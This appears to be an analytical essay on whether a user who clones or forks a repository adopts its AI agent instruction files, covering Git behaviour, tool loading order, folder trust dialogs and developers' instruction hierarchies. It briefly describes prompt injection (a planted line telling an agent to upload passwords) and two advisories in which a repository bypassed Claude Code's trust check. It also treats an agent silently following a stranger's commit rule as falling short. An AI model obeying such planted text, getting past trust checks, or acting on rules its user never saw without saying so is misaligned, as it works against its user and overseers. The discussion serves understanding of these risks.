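# Whether Cloning or Forking a Repository Adopts Its AI Agent Instruction Files

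## What is copied when a repository is cloned or forked

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task. Many software projects now include a text file of instructions for these agents, most often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and sometimes .cursorrules. These instruction files contain notes on how the project works and rules for the agent. They are stored with the project's other files, so anyone who copies the project also gets them, and many agents load them automatically.

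Suppose a programmer wants to use a stranger's date-parsing library but finds that it mishandles leap years. She copies the project to her machine, starts a coding agent in the folder, and asks it only to fix the bug and commit the fix. The agent does this, but it also writes a regression test, words the commit message in a fixed format, and omits the line it would normally add to credit itself as co-author. It does these three extra things because of rules in the library's AGENTS.md, a file she has never opened.

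The agent fixed the bug, but it left out the credit line because of a rule set by a maintainer the user has never met, and her employer may well want AI-written commits marked. The agent was entitled to treat that rule as hers only if something she did made it hers. She copied the repository and started an agent inside it, and both are weak grounds. Does copying a project make its instructions the user's own?

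Whether the rule is good doesn't determine whether it is hers. Most programmers would welcome a regression test, but the fact that she would have agreed to it doesn't mean she gave the instruction. She could also read a silly rule and decide to keep it, which would make it hers. Prompt injection is the extreme case, in which someone places text where an AI system will read it, in order to make the system act against its user's wishes. If a line told the agent to upload her passwords, the damage would be reason enough to ignore it. Harmless rules are a better test because the only doubt is whether they have her authority.

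A principal is a party whose instructions an AI system is supposed to act on. The programmer is a principal of her agent, but the library's maintainer is not, unless the programmer's actions or a decision by the agent's developer give his file that standing. A user adopts a file's instructions by making them her own, so that an agent may treat them as hers.

### Repositories, clones and forks

A repository is a project's files and the history of their changes. Most projects keep that history with Git, a program that stores snapshots called commits. Files in those snapshots are tracked. Scratch notes that a maintainer never commits are untracked and stay on the maintainer's machine.

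A clone is a copy of a repository on the user's own machine. A fork is a copy under the user's own account on a hosting service such as GitHub, where she can change and publish it. The original is called the upstream repository. GitHub's *About forks* likens forks to independent copies and notes that, unlike changes in a clone, changes in a fork can go back to the original through a pull request, a proposal that the upstream maintainers accept or reject. Many people fork a repository and then clone the fork. If the programmer had done this, the AGENTS.md would now be on a page under her name, although the commit that introduced it would still carry the maintainer's name.

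A cloned or forked repository can still receive later changes from the original. A pull fetches those changes and merges them into the user's copy. According to Git's glossary, merging is an automatic process that finds what has changed on each side since the two diverged and applies all of it together, and a person has to step in only where the changes conflict. A pull can therefore add new instruction files to the copy or change existing ones.

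### What a clone brings along

The commands below clone the invented library, list its instruction files, and then inspect two places where Git stores its own data. The output is shortened.

```
$ git clone <address of the library> dateparse
$ cd dateparse
$ git ls-files '*AGENTS.md' '*CLAUDE.md' '*.cursorrules'
AGENTS.md
CLAUDE.md
packages/parser/AGENTS.md
$ ls .git/hooks
commit-msg.sample
pre-commit.sample
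$ git config --local --get-regexp '^remote'
remote.origin.url <address of the library>
remote.origin.fetch +refs/heads/*:refs/remotes/origin/*
```

According to Git's manual for `git clone`, the first command creates a new directory, fetches the history, records each upstream branch (a line of development), and checks out the branch that is currently active upstream. Checking out a branch writes its tracked files into the folder where the user can see and edit them. The third command lists the tracked files whose names match a pattern. The asterisk matches across folders, so the list includes the AGENTS.md two levels down.

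Cloning copies the whole repository, without the user selecting files. Git handles an instruction file like any other text file, such as the licence or the source code. Forking on GitHub also copies the complete repository.

Some options of the clone command limit which files Git downloads or writes to disk, but none works well for leaving out agent instruction files. With `--no-checkout`, Git fetches the history but writes out no files, so the user doesn't get the library either. With `--filter=blob:none`, Git delays downloading the current files' contents only until it checks out the branch. With `--sparse`, it starts with only the files in the top-level directory, which is where the main AGENTS.md usually sits. The `--depth` option shortens the history but doesn't affect the current files.

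"Cannot decline" needs a small qualification, because a user who knows that the file exists can clone without a checkout and then check out everything else manually, or delete the file after it arrives. The programmer in the example did not know about the file, and an ordinary `git clone` would not have alerted her to it.

### What Git leaves behind

The other two commands show files and settings that did not come from the stranger. Hooks are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as before it records a commit. By default they live in a folder inside `.git`, the directory where Git keeps its own records. The clone contains only sample hooks, which stay inactive until someone renames them. Git copied these samples from templates in the user's own installation, and a note in the source history of Git's *clone* command describes this as part of the design, with hooks off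 by default. The local configuration is also new. Git wrote the two lines in the output during the clone to record where the project came from, so that Git can find it on later pulls.

For security, cloning leaves out hooks and configuration, both of which can make Git run arbitrary commands. Git's main manual page therefore calls it "generally safe" to clone a repository with untrusted content and inspect its history. Atlassian, which sells Git hosting software, explains in its *HowTo* support page on hook restrictions that if hooks installed themselves, any repository a person cloned would have full control of that person's system.

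This protection is inconvenient, and developers have complained about it. In *Git Hooks*, a message to Git's mailing list, Duggina (2017) asked why hooks could not be stored outside the `.git` directory like other project files. A team that wanted everyone to run the same checks had to have each developer copy the scripts or use an add-on tool such as husky or pre-commit. This extra step means that a user who receives a stranger's hook must act deliberately before it can run.

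This protection depends on cloning. If the programmer had instead downloaded the library as a zip archive with its `.git` directory inside, she would have received the maintainer's hooks and configuration too, and Git would use both as usual. Git normally refuses to work in a repository that belongs to another user of the machine, but she would own the files she unpacked, so the check would pass. Git's manual recommends cloning the unpacked folder with the `--no-local` option and working in the clean copy, which would have none of the maintainer's hooks but would still contain AGENTS.md.

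Git therefore separates what it might execute from what it only stores, and an instruction file is only stored. That was an easy decision when text files did nothing until a person read them. Even then, some tracked files could run code, since build scripts and tests run when the user builds or tests the project. "Generally safe" covers only cloning a repository and looking around in it. But a build script runs because the user asked for a build, whereas in the leap-year case the user asked for a bug fix and the rule about credit lines took effect during that work.

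Git's treatment of hooks is a partial precedent for agent instruction files. Under Git's design, copying a repository does not count as consent to run its author's automation, and one could reasonably argue that it should not count as consent for an agent to follow the author's rules either. But Git's reason concerns arbitrary commands, and a rule about commit messages is very different from an arbitrary command. The manual's security advice is about damage to the user's machine and does not address whose instructions a text file contains.

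### How common the files are and what they hold

Many popular projects have such files. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports that 6,006 of 22,854 public GitHub repositories, or 26.3%, had at least one file named exactly AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top-level folder. The census took every repository returned by GitHub's search on 16 October 2026 that had at least 1,000 stars (users' public bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), had been updated in the previous 90 days, had one of thirteen programming languages as its main language, and was neither a fork nor archived.

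The share rises with popularity:

| Stars | Repositories | With AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–5,000 | 16,619 | 23.2% |
| 5,000–10,000 | 3,087 | 31.2% |
| 10,000–100,000 | 3,059 | 37.0% |
| over 100,000 | 89 | 59.6% |

The most popular tier is so small that nine more or nine fewer repositories would move its figure by ten percentage points, but the trend across the other tiers is based on thousands of repositories. The share also varies by language, from 40.8% of TypeScript projects to 13.0% of C projects. Counting other formats, such as the files for GitHub Copilot and Cursor, raises the total to only 29.1%, and .cursorrules has become rare, at 0.4%.

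When a project has both main files, one usually just points to the other, so Zarzycki joined them and treated the result as one instruction set. The median set has 818 words, which a person can read in about four minutes, so the programmer could have read the file. But one set in ten has more than 3,000 words, and she would have to read a set for every library she copies.

Zarzycki estimated that 98.2% of these sets contain at least one rule. Rules make up about half of the statements in an average repository, and the rest are descriptions and references, such as commands and pointers. Language models split the files into 341,852 statements, and a model then classified those from a sample of 992 repositories, which Zarzycki weighted to represent the whole collection. Zarzycki also classified 60 statements by hand before seeing the models' labels. Excluding references, the hand and model labels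 agreed on rule versus description in 82–83% of cases. This check was small and done by one person, but the sets average 57 statements each, so errors at that rate would seldom make a set full of rules appear to have none. Figures on what the rules are about are less reliable, because agreement on subject area was only 43–50%.

With that caution, all three kinds of rule in the leap-year case occur in real projects. Among files with rules on commit messages, 36.7% require the structured format known as Conventional Commits, 7.4% prohibit crediting the AI in commit messages, and 3.5% require it. Among files with rules on writing tests, 14.3% require a regression test for a bug fix. A programmer who cloned one project that requires crediting the AI and one that prohibits it could find her agent crediting itself in only one of them, though her own wishes hadn't changed. She might not learn why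 from reading the file, since 74.0% of the directives in an average repository are given without a reason. The maintainer may not have written every line, since some of the text comes from generators and other projects, and most projects keep editing it after the first version.

These numbers describe active, popular projects, but most GitHub repositories are neither active nor popular. If the trend with stars continues below 1,000, where the census has no data, the chance that an obscure library has an instruction file is lower than 26.3%. The census also missed files in subfolders like the one in the example, which biases its figure downward. Because Zarzycki measured whether files were present, not whether agents were used, the figures don't show how often an agent acted on one.

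The exclusion of forks matters most for the question of adoption, because a fork puts an instruction file under the name of someone who may never have read it. Leaving forks out made sense for a study of what projects write, since including a thousand forks would count the same text a thousand times. The census covers 6,006 originals, and nobody has counted how many copies of them exist on GitHub or on private machines.

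## How tools load the file and what the folder trust question asks

After the clone, the library's instruction files are only text on the programmer's disk. They affect her bug fix once a program, here called the tool, sends them to a language model and carries out the edits and commands the model proposes. The programmer started the tool with one command, and the tool selected the instruction files to send.

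### From an opened folder to the model's input

Suppose she starts Claude Code, a tool made by the AI company Anthropic, in the `dateparse` folder. Each session begins with a fresh context window, which is the text the model can take into account. Before she types anything, Claude Code loads instruction files into it. According to Anthropic, it first loads any file her employer has installed for the whole machine, then her personal file at `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, then the project's files. It looks for project files in `dateparse` and every folder above it, and joins them in order from the top of the file system down. It loads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only when the model reads or edits another file there.

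The tool strips out block-level HTML comments before passing the file to the model. Wherever the file contains an import (a path with an @ sign in front), the tool also loads the file at that path. Imported files can import others, up to four steps deep. So a user who reads every line of CLAUDE.md may still have seen only part of what the model will get.

The tool sends the finished text to the model as a user message, after the system prompt, which contains the tool developer's standing instructions. Her request to fix the leap-year bug is also a user message, so the maintainer's rule about credit lines reaches the model through the same channel as her own words. The authority of text in that channel depends on the rules that AI developers publish for their models. Anthropic describes the file as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

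The sentence that introduces the file could strongly affect how the model treats it. If the tool wrote "the user's instructions follow", the model might treat the maintainer's rules as the user's own. If it wrote "Notes found in this repository", the model might not assume they came from the user. Neither Anthropic's page on instruction files nor OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, the corresponding page for its tool Codex, includes such a sentence. Tools can mark where a text came from. In a release of 18 September 2026, Anthropic began putting a header over the results of subagents, helpers that the main agent starts for part of a job, so that their text "cannot pass as the session's own instructions". The same technique would work for an AGENTS.md that somebody else wrote.

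In the invented library, a CLAUDE.md sits next to the AGENTS.md that holds the three rules, so Claude Code loads only the CLAUDE.md by default. The rules can still reach the model if CLAUDE.md points to AGENTS.md, as Zarzycki found it usually does when a project has both. Claude Code inserts the rules itself if the pointer is `@AGENTS.md`, but if it is a sentence such as "see AGENTS.md for our conventions", the model sees them only if it opens the file. The form the maintainer chose could therefore affect whether the programmer's commit carries a credit line.

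Claude Code also adds its own guidance about commits. Anthropic advises users whose CLAUDE.md sets commit rules to turn off the built-in guidance, because the two can conflict. In the leap-year case, Claude Code followed the maintainer's rule rather than its own default. The programmer had no part in that choice because she had seen neither text.

### One clone, several instruction sets

The AGENTS.md format doesn't settle which file a tool should prefer. According to Augment Code's *AGENTS.md vs CLAUDE.md*, a vendor's guide to which tool opens which file, the specification leaves precedence between tools underspecified, and when a project's files differ, nobody notices until an agent breaks a convention that one of them states plainly. The two tools with the fullest documentation differ on almost every point:

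| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | CLAUDE.md, .claude/CLAUDE.md and CLAUDE.local.md; AGENTS.md only if none of these exists | AGENTS.override.md, else AGENTS.md, else a fallback name from the settings; one file per folder |
| Folders searched at the start | The starting folder and every folder above it | From the project's top folder down to the starting folder |
| Subfolders below the starting folder | Load when the model works on a file there | Codex doesn't search them |
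| Personal file | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | `~/.codex/AGENTS.md` |
| Conflicting rules | The model may follow either | The file closest to the starting folder overrides |
| Size limit | Skips any single file over 4 MiB | Stops adding files at 32 KiB in total |
| Place in the input | User message after the system prompt | "Combined prompt", with no role named |

Codex's limit is roughly 5,000 English words, which is enough for the instructions of most projects in Zarzycki's census but can be too little for a very large repository. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Advanced AGENTS.md Patterns for Monorepos* that Codex cuts the text at the limit without warning, possibly before it reaches the files in the deepest folders, which are the most specific.

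GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which works in the background, reads the widest range of instruction files. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) lists a top-level AGENTS.md, other AGENTS.md files for specific parts of a project, two of GitHub's own formats under `.github`, and the CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md files associated with Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI.

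Cursor keeps its rules in `.cursor/rules/` or `.cursorrules`. Claude Code doesn't load those, but its `/init` command reads them when it drafts a project's CLAUDE.md and includes the relevant parts. A maintainer's Cursor rule can therefore end up in a new CLAUDE.md, and if the programmer commits that draft, the commit history will list her as the author of a rule she may never have noticed.

The tools treat the third file in the listing, `packages/parser/AGENTS.md`, differently. When started in the top folder, both Claude Code and Codex ignore it. Claude Code does so by default because it uses the CLAUDE.md there instead of every AGENTS.md in the project. Codex does so, even if the leap-year bug is in the parser, because it stops searching at the folder where it starts. If she had started Codex inside `packages/parser`, it would have read both AGENTS.md files and put the parser's last. Copilot's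 agent would apply the parser's file to work on the parser.

She cloned the same way every time. If cloning made the files hers, she would have adopted all three at once, including one that her tool never opened. If adoption depended on loading instead, her instructions would change whenever she started Codex one folder further down. Neither result sounds like something a person decides. The tool's search order determines what the model reads, and it would be odd if it also determined what the user had endorsed.

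A stranger's instructions can also override her own. Suppose she has written in `~/.codex/AGENTS.md`, the personal file that Codex reads in every repository, that all AI-written commits must carry a credit line. Codex reads her file first and the library's file afterwards. According to OpenAI, files closer to the starting folder "override earlier guidance because they appear later in the combined prompt". So if the two files directly conflict, Codex is designed to follow the library's.

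OpenAI's *Customization* says the personal file is for "you as a developer" and the repository's file is for "your team". Within one team, it makes sense for the repository's specific rules to override the developer's general ones, because the developer belongs to the group that wrote both. When the repository belongs to someone else's team, the same order ranks strangers' rules above the user's. OpenAI surely didn't intend this, but the search procedure it describes doesn't check whose team the repository belongs to.

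Anthropic seems to have moved away from the same position. An earlier copy of its *How Claude remembers your project* gave project rules "higher priority" than the user's personal rules because they load later. The loading order is the same in the current text, but Anthropic now writes that neither set overrides the other and that Claude may follow either one. This is better for the user than having her rules rank lower by design, though a user who has written down a preference could fairly expect Claude to favor it over a stranger's. In both tools, the ranking is also only a tendency of the model, because the program arranges the text but doesn't enforce which rule wins.

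### A file that began to load in September 2026

Until that month, Claude Code didn't read AGENTS.md. Anthropic had advised creating a CLAUDE.md that imported it, so the maintainer or the user had to connect the two deliberately. Since the release of 18 September, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md by default in projects without a CLAUDE.md. On 23 September Anthropic extended this to people who use the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services and to those who have turned off usage reporting.

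The change is convenient because a project already set up for other agents now works without an extra file. But it can also affect folders that users have already trusted. Suppose a programmer cloned a library with an AGENTS.md but no CLAUDE.md in August, told Claude Code that she trusted the folder, and updated the tool in October. The AGENTS.md would start shaping her sessions after the update, though she had made no decision about the file. Because the folder already counted as trusted, by Anthropic's account of the trust dialog, the update would not have triggered it again. Interactive sessions do display a useful notice that Claude Code found no CLAUDE.md and loaded AGENTS.md, with the path, but the notice appears after the tool has loaded the file.

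Under the new default, even a careful user can accidentally stop Claude Code from reading a project's AGENTS.md. A CLAUDE.local.md holds a person's private notes on one project, and people normally tell Git to ignore it. Claude Code counts it as a CLAUDE.md when deciding whether to read AGENTS.md. If the library ships only an AGENTS.md, and the programmer, annoyed about the missing credit line, creates a CLAUDE.local.md with the single rule "always credit the AI", she gets her credit line, but Claude Code stops reading AGENTS.md. She loses the regression-test rule, the commit format, and any instructions the file contained for building and testing the library.

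A CLAUDE.md in any folder above the project, such as one she keeps in `~/code` for all her work, has the same effect, but her personal file in `~/.claude` does not. To load both CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, she has to change a setting called Project instructions. Claude Code reads that setting from her own configuration or her employer's and ignores it in the project's settings files, so a repository can't set it for her.

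An AGENTS.md file can therefore be in the model's input without the user having accepted it, or missing without her having rejected it, so someone inspecting her session could not infer her wishes from whether the file was loaded.

### One question for the whole folder

Before most of this happens, many tools prompt the user to decide whether to trust the folder. The idea came from code editors, where it addressed the risk of running programs from an untrusted folder. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* (2021) describes how extensions to its editor VS Code had each begun to show their own warnings. The extension for Jupyter notebooks warned about scripts embedded in a notebook. The one for ESLint, a JavaScript checker, had to warn users as soon as they opened a folder, because it ran immediately. Users saw a series of slightly different prompts, none of which covered the whole folder, and developers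 were adding another for each new vulnerability. Microsoft called this "a losing battle" and had the editor show a single trust prompt instead.

Replacing many prompts with one makes sense because people who see many prompts stop reading them but may think about a single question when they open a folder. One question could replace the smaller prompts because they all covered the same risk, that code from the folder might run on the user's machine. Microsoft's current documentation, also titled *Workspace Trust*, still describes the choice as whether VS Code and its extensions may execute the project's code without explicit approval. A user who is unsure can browse the code in Restricted Mode.

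Coding agents adopted the folder trust question, and in most of them it still mainly controls things that run or that loosen restrictions. In Claude Code, a repository can ship a settings file with allow rules, which let the agent use certain commands without asking. Those rules apply only after the user trusts the folder. Allow rules in the user's local settings file don't need that step because, Anthropic says, "this file is yours rather than the repository's". So Claude Code distinguishes the user's own files from the project's when it applies permissions. It can enforce permissions but not the instructions in a CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic explains shape what Claude tries to do and can't change what Claude Code allows.

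Claude Code also asks for separate approval of particular items. One approval covers MCP servers, which are programs that offer an agent extra tools. Another covers imports of files outside the project folder. Its dialog lists the files, and the imports stay off if the user declines. Anthropic says this dialog protects against "files other people commit to a shared project". A stranger's CLAUDE.md also fits that description, although the same page introduces CLAUDE.md files as "instructions you write".

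Vaughan reports that Codex loads a project's own configuration file only if the project is trusted. OpenAI's account of how Codex finds AGENTS.md includes no such condition. But Vaughan also reports that the configuration file can name additional files for Codex to treat as instructions, so trusting the folder could allow the repository's configuration to add to the instructions the model receives.

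Gemini CLI doesn't ask whether to trust a folder unless the user has turned the feature on. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, the tool then scans the folder, shows what it found, and offers to trust the folder, trust its parent folder, or not trust it. If the user declines, the tool runs in a safe mode. It ignores the project's settings and environment files, connects to no MCP servers, loads no custom commands, and asks before every action. It also stops loading text automatically "from directories specified in local settings". That phrase doesn't make clear whether a GEMINI.md in the project folder itself still loads, which is the main thing a user asking about adoption would want to know. Anthropic's security page similarly explains when the trust dialog appears but doesn't mention how declining affects CLAUDE.md.

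Snowflake, a data company whose CoCo Desktop includes a coding agent, says that "AGENTS.md instructions", hooks, servers and file access stay off until the user trusts a workspace.

### What a yes can show

Claude Code's dialog reportedly asks whether the folder is "a project you created or one you trust", so a user can say yes for either reason. A user who created the project probably wrote its AGENTS.md or at least had the chance to, but a user who trusts it may only mean that it is well known and unlikely to harm her computer. Claude Code saves the acceptance for the directory, and an agent can't later tell from it which reason she had.

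The programmer in the example would honestly click yes on the second ground, because she trusts the library enough to build it into her employer's product. Relying on its date arithmetic doesn't imply that she wants its maintainer to decide how her commits read.

The dialogs also give users little information about the instruction text. Gemini CLI's dialog is the most informative one described here. Google lists what it displays as commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills, and settings that override the user's own, but the list does not include instruction files such as GEMINI.md. A user could therefore review every entry carefully and approve the folder without knowing that it contains rules for their agent.

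A user's yes to the trust question can also cover files she has never read. If she trusts a parent folder in Gemini CLI, she trusts every subfolder, including repositories she hasn't cloned yet. When Gemini CLI is connected to a code editor, it uses the editor's record of trust ahead of its own, so her answer about whether the editor may run a project's code also applies to the agent. These are sensible ways to avoid asking twice about safety, but they don't show that she accepted any particular sentence in an instruction file.

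So the click shows that she permits the agent to work in the folder and the tool to use the project's configuration. It shows perhaps nothing about her view of the wording of a file that the dialog doesn't display. IBM's *Trusted folders*, for the company's tool Bob Shell, advises users to trust only folders with code they "have reviewed or created". A user who followed that advice to the letter would have read the instruction file, and her yes would mean much more. But the difference would come from her having read the file, and the tool's records would show the same yes from a colleague who hadn't.

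Instruction files are common in popular projects, and a programmer who uses agents every day knows that agents read them. When she lets one work in the folder, she expects it to run the project's tests and match its style. Her click to trust the folder therefore seems like decent evidence that she wants the agent to work the way the project works. It is weaker evidence that she accepts a rule about how the agent credits itself, which she had no particular reason to expect and which her employer may care about.

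The objection is strongest for a tool like CoCo Desktop, whose documentation says that it loads AGENTS.md only after the user trusts the folder. A user who has read that page knows that agreeing turns the instructions on. But CoCo Desktop replaces the chat with the trust prompt until she agrees, so she can't use the agent in that folder otherwise. People who need the agent will agree whatever they think of the file, so their agreement reveals little about whether they accept its instructions. Snowflake also notes that adding a workspace to the app's Agent Manager trusts it automatically.

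The folder trust question matters more now than it did when tools asked about each step. In Claude Code's manual mode, the programmer would have seen the commit command and had to approve it before it ran, so she might have noticed the missing credit line. Anthropic now starts interactive sessions in auto mode by default, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it judges unsafe. An uncredited commit isn't unsafe, so the folder trust question may be the only one she answers in the whole session.

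None of this refutes the case for a simple question. Asking her to approve every rule in a typical file would bring back the prompts that Microsoft was right to get rid of. But a dialog can name a file without asking a second question. Gemini CLI already scans the folder and prints what it finds, and one more line, "AGENTS.md, 818 words, not written by you", would cost the user a second or two. Her yes would then at least refer to the file. (Whether the answer should lapse when the file changes is a further problem.)

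### Answers that the user did not give

A record that a folder is trusted shows what the user decided only if the user created it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed two flaws in Claude Code that let a repository get past the trust check without the user's approval. Crosley (2026), in *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust*, dates the advisories to 18 March and 24 April and gives both a severity of 7.7 on the ten-point CVSS scale. In the March case, Claude Code read a settings file from the repository before checking for trust, and that file could satisfy the check. In the April case, a malicious repository could also bypass the trust dialog. Crosley argues that two such bypasses within six weeks are no coincidence. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, but even without one, a repository can't be allowed to help decide whether it is trusted.

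These were security flaws that might have let hostile code run. They matter less for adoption, but on an affected version, a session could proceed as if the user had agreed when she had never seen the question. An agent that took "this folder is trusted" as her endorsement of the AGENTS.md would then be relying on a signal from the same repository that supplied the file.

Companies often run coding agents in automated pipelines, for example to check every proposed change, where no user is present to answer a trust dialog. Gemini CLI, with folder trust turned on, stops with an error if the folder is untrusted, unless whoever set up the run passed an option to skip the check. In that case, somebody has at least made a decision. Claude Code shows its trust dialog only in interactive sessions, and Anthropic stated in an older version of its security page that the non-interactive `-p` option disables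 the check. IBM warns that Bob Shell, when it runs without a user, treats any folder with no recorded decision as trusted, and tells users to decide beforehand. In such a run, "trusted" is the program's default and doesn't mean that anyone has judged the folder or the AGENTS.md inside it.

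## What AI developers' published rules say

AI developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to treat text like the library's rules. OpenAI's Model Spec discusses AGENTS.md by name, while Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models covers instructions in documents generally. Both describe goals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

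### A request can lend authority to a file

In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by their source. Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and nobody can override them. Below them, in order, are system messages from OpenAI, instructions from developers who build products on its models, instructions from users, and guidelines that context alone can override. Text in quotation marks, text in a data format such as XML, and tool outputs (what a program returns when the model calls it) have no authority. If the agent runs a command to read AGENTS.md, the text comes back as a tool output. By default, then, an instruction in the file such as "omit the credit line" is information about the file, and the model has no duty to obey it.

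A user or developer can delegate authority to an agent instruction file. The first Model Spec, from 2024, required "explicit instructions provided in unquoted text" to do this, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Under that rule, a programmer who only asks for a bug fix and never mentions AGENTS.md delegates nothing. The October 2025 version also allows implicit delegation. When a user asks a coding assistant to implement a feature, OpenAI expects the model to follow AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* call this a clarification and say the model should follow tool output only if doing so matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

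The change is sensible, because a request to fix a bug omits many details, such as which command runs the tests and how the commit message should read. OpenAI writes in *our approach to the model spec* that it expects models in agentic settings to fill in such details while carefully controlling side effects. A project's own notes are an obvious place to find those details.

OpenAI published a larger revision on 29 October 2026, organized around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Its release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, announces new guidance on context, oversight and side effects and mentions no change to delegation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the changelog lists an update to the chain of command, OpenAI's name for the ranking. But thezvi compared the two versions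 in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". The 2025 passage on AGENTS files is therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's position, even if the wording has changed.

In that passage, the user's request, not cloning, gives the file its authority. This makes delegated authority narrower than adoption. If the programmer had adopted the rule about credit lines, it would apply in every session until she dropped it, whereas a delegated rule applies only where it is relevant to her request. If she had asked the agent to explain how the parser handles time zones, the commit rules would not have affected the answer.

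Delegation can also cover only part of a text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer gives the model a customer's communication preferences and tells it to use them for style but not for substance. The preferences include a thank-you at the end of each reply and any shipping discount the customer wants. The model should say thank you and refuse the discount. A user could divide an AGENTS.md in the same way, accepting its build commands and rejecting its statements about credit.

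### Ignore, follow, ask, or proceed and say so

Even without such a division, OpenAI wants the model to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are "clearly intended and low risk". If an instruction might be intended but could cause serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should act on its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption and uncertainty in the final answer".

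An instruction to upload passwords has nothing to do with leap years, so the agent should ignore it. The agent should write the regression test because it supports the fix and the programmer can easily delete it. It should follow the commit format for the same reasons. If the file also included an instruction to publish a new release after every fix, the agent should ask the programmer first. The maintainer may want that on his own machine, but on hers it could send unfinished code to other people.

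The credit line is a harder case. The rule is relevant because she asked for a commit, and she can still amend the commit afterwards, but it isn't clear that she wants the line left out. OpenAI tells the model to assume that users have the preferences of an average, reasonable person. That doesn't help much here, because Zarzycki found projects that prohibit the credit and projects that require it. The agent therefore has to make its best guess and tell her what it did, for example "I left out the co-author line because AGENTS.md asks for that." If the agent in the example omitted the line without telling her, it fell short of OpenAI's standard, even if it guessed right.

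OpenAI doesn't say who has to intend an instruction for it to be "clearly intended". The user's intention presumably counts, rather than the maintainer's, because OpenAI warns in the same passage about instructions "that the user would not intend the assistant to follow". The maintainer obviously intended all three rules, but the user can have intended a rule she has never seen only through a general wish for the agent to work the way the project works. That wish is as weak a basis for the credit rule as it was for the folder trust question.

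In a passage from the 2026 revision that thezvi quotes, OpenAI tells the model not to treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. The passage is about people who might regret an angry email, but it applies equally to an agent's guess that the programmer would accept the regression test.

### Anthropic's constitution

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 sets a similar default. It separates Claude's principals (Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users) from everything else in a conversation, including documents, search results and tool outputs. It says Claude should treat instructions from those other sources as information, not as directives in their own right. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but should consider the fact that they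 are there when deciding how to act on its principals' guidance.

For most rules in an AGENTS.md, this leads to the same behavior as OpenAI's implicit delegation. "Run the tests with this command" is useful information about the project, and an agent trying to fix the bug properly will use it. The credit rule is different because it describes which commits the maintainer accepts. That matters if the programmer plans to send him her fix as a pull request, but not if she is fixing a private copy for her employer's product. The agent would have to know what she plans to do with the fix, and she didn't say in her request.

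### The format's own conflict rule

The AGENTS.md format also has a rule for conflicts. According to the copy of its FAQ that Mintlify hosts, the AGENTS.md closest to the edited file takes precedence over those further away, and the user's explicit chat prompts override everything. If the programmer types "credit yourself in the commit", that instruction overrides the library's rule.

The rule helps only a user who knows there is something to override. The programmer typed nothing about credit, so nothing conflicted with the maintainer's preference and it took effect. The rule also protects only what she says in chat, not preferences saved in a personal instruction file. The code editor Zed, like Codex, ranks such a file below the project's, so to be sure of her credit line there, she would have to type the request in every session.

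### One rule, several roles

OpenAI discusses AGENTS.md as a tool output, which an agent comes across while it works. Many tools instead insert the file before the work begins. Its default authority then depends on the role, or source label, of the message that contains it. Claude Code uses a user message, and so does Codex, according to the unsigned site agentconfig-ing. Everruns' *AGENTS.md*, a documentation page for another agent tool, describes placing the text in XML tags at the start of the system prompt and rereading the file on every turn.

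Here is how "omit the credit line" would fare under the October 2025 ranking, read literally, if the model were one of OpenAI's:

| How the rule reaches the model | Default authority | If the user types "credit the AI" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the file with a command | None, though her request may lend some | Her words win |
| The tool inserts it as plain text in a user message | The user's | Her words win because they come later |
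| The tool inserts it as plain text in its system prompt | The developer's | The maintainer's rule wins |
| The tool inserts it in its system prompt inside XML tags | None, unless the text around it lends some | Her words win, unless the tool's own text ranks the file above her |

In every case, the maintainer wrote the rule and the programmer hasn't read it. The cases differ only in how the rule is presented to the model. Putting it in a plain system prompt gives the strangest result. OpenAI reserves true system messages for itself, so a system prompt written by another company counts as a developer message and outranks the user. The maintainer's preference about commits would then override the one the programmer typed, even though the format's own rule gives priority to what the user types.

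OpenAI counts XML as a form of quotation, so putting the text in XML tags removes its authority. A sentence in front of the text can restore that authority. The developer chriscalo writes that Claude Code introduces CLAUDE.md with wording about overriding the model's default behavior. If so, Anthropic, as a principal, has told the model to follow the file. But Anthropic wrote that sentence for every repository, so it can't be evidence of what a particular user thinks of a particular file.

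OpenAI asks the model to respect the intent behind instructions as well as their wording, so a sensible model wouldn't read the ranking so literally. Hardly any tool maker would want a library's maintainer to overrule its own customer. OpenAI also describes the user role as partly a "catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so a user didn't necessarily write everything that carries that label. It tells the model to look for unmarked outside text in a message and to treat it as if it were in quotation marks, especially when the user may not have noticed the instructions. An inserted AGENTS.md fits that description well. A model that recognized it would treat the file as having no authority of its own, and would decide how to use it from what the request for a bug fix implies.

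But the model has to recognize the text first. According to agentconfig-ing, Codex precedes each file with a header naming its directory. The header helps by showing that the text came from a file, but it doesn't show whether the user or a stranger wrote it.

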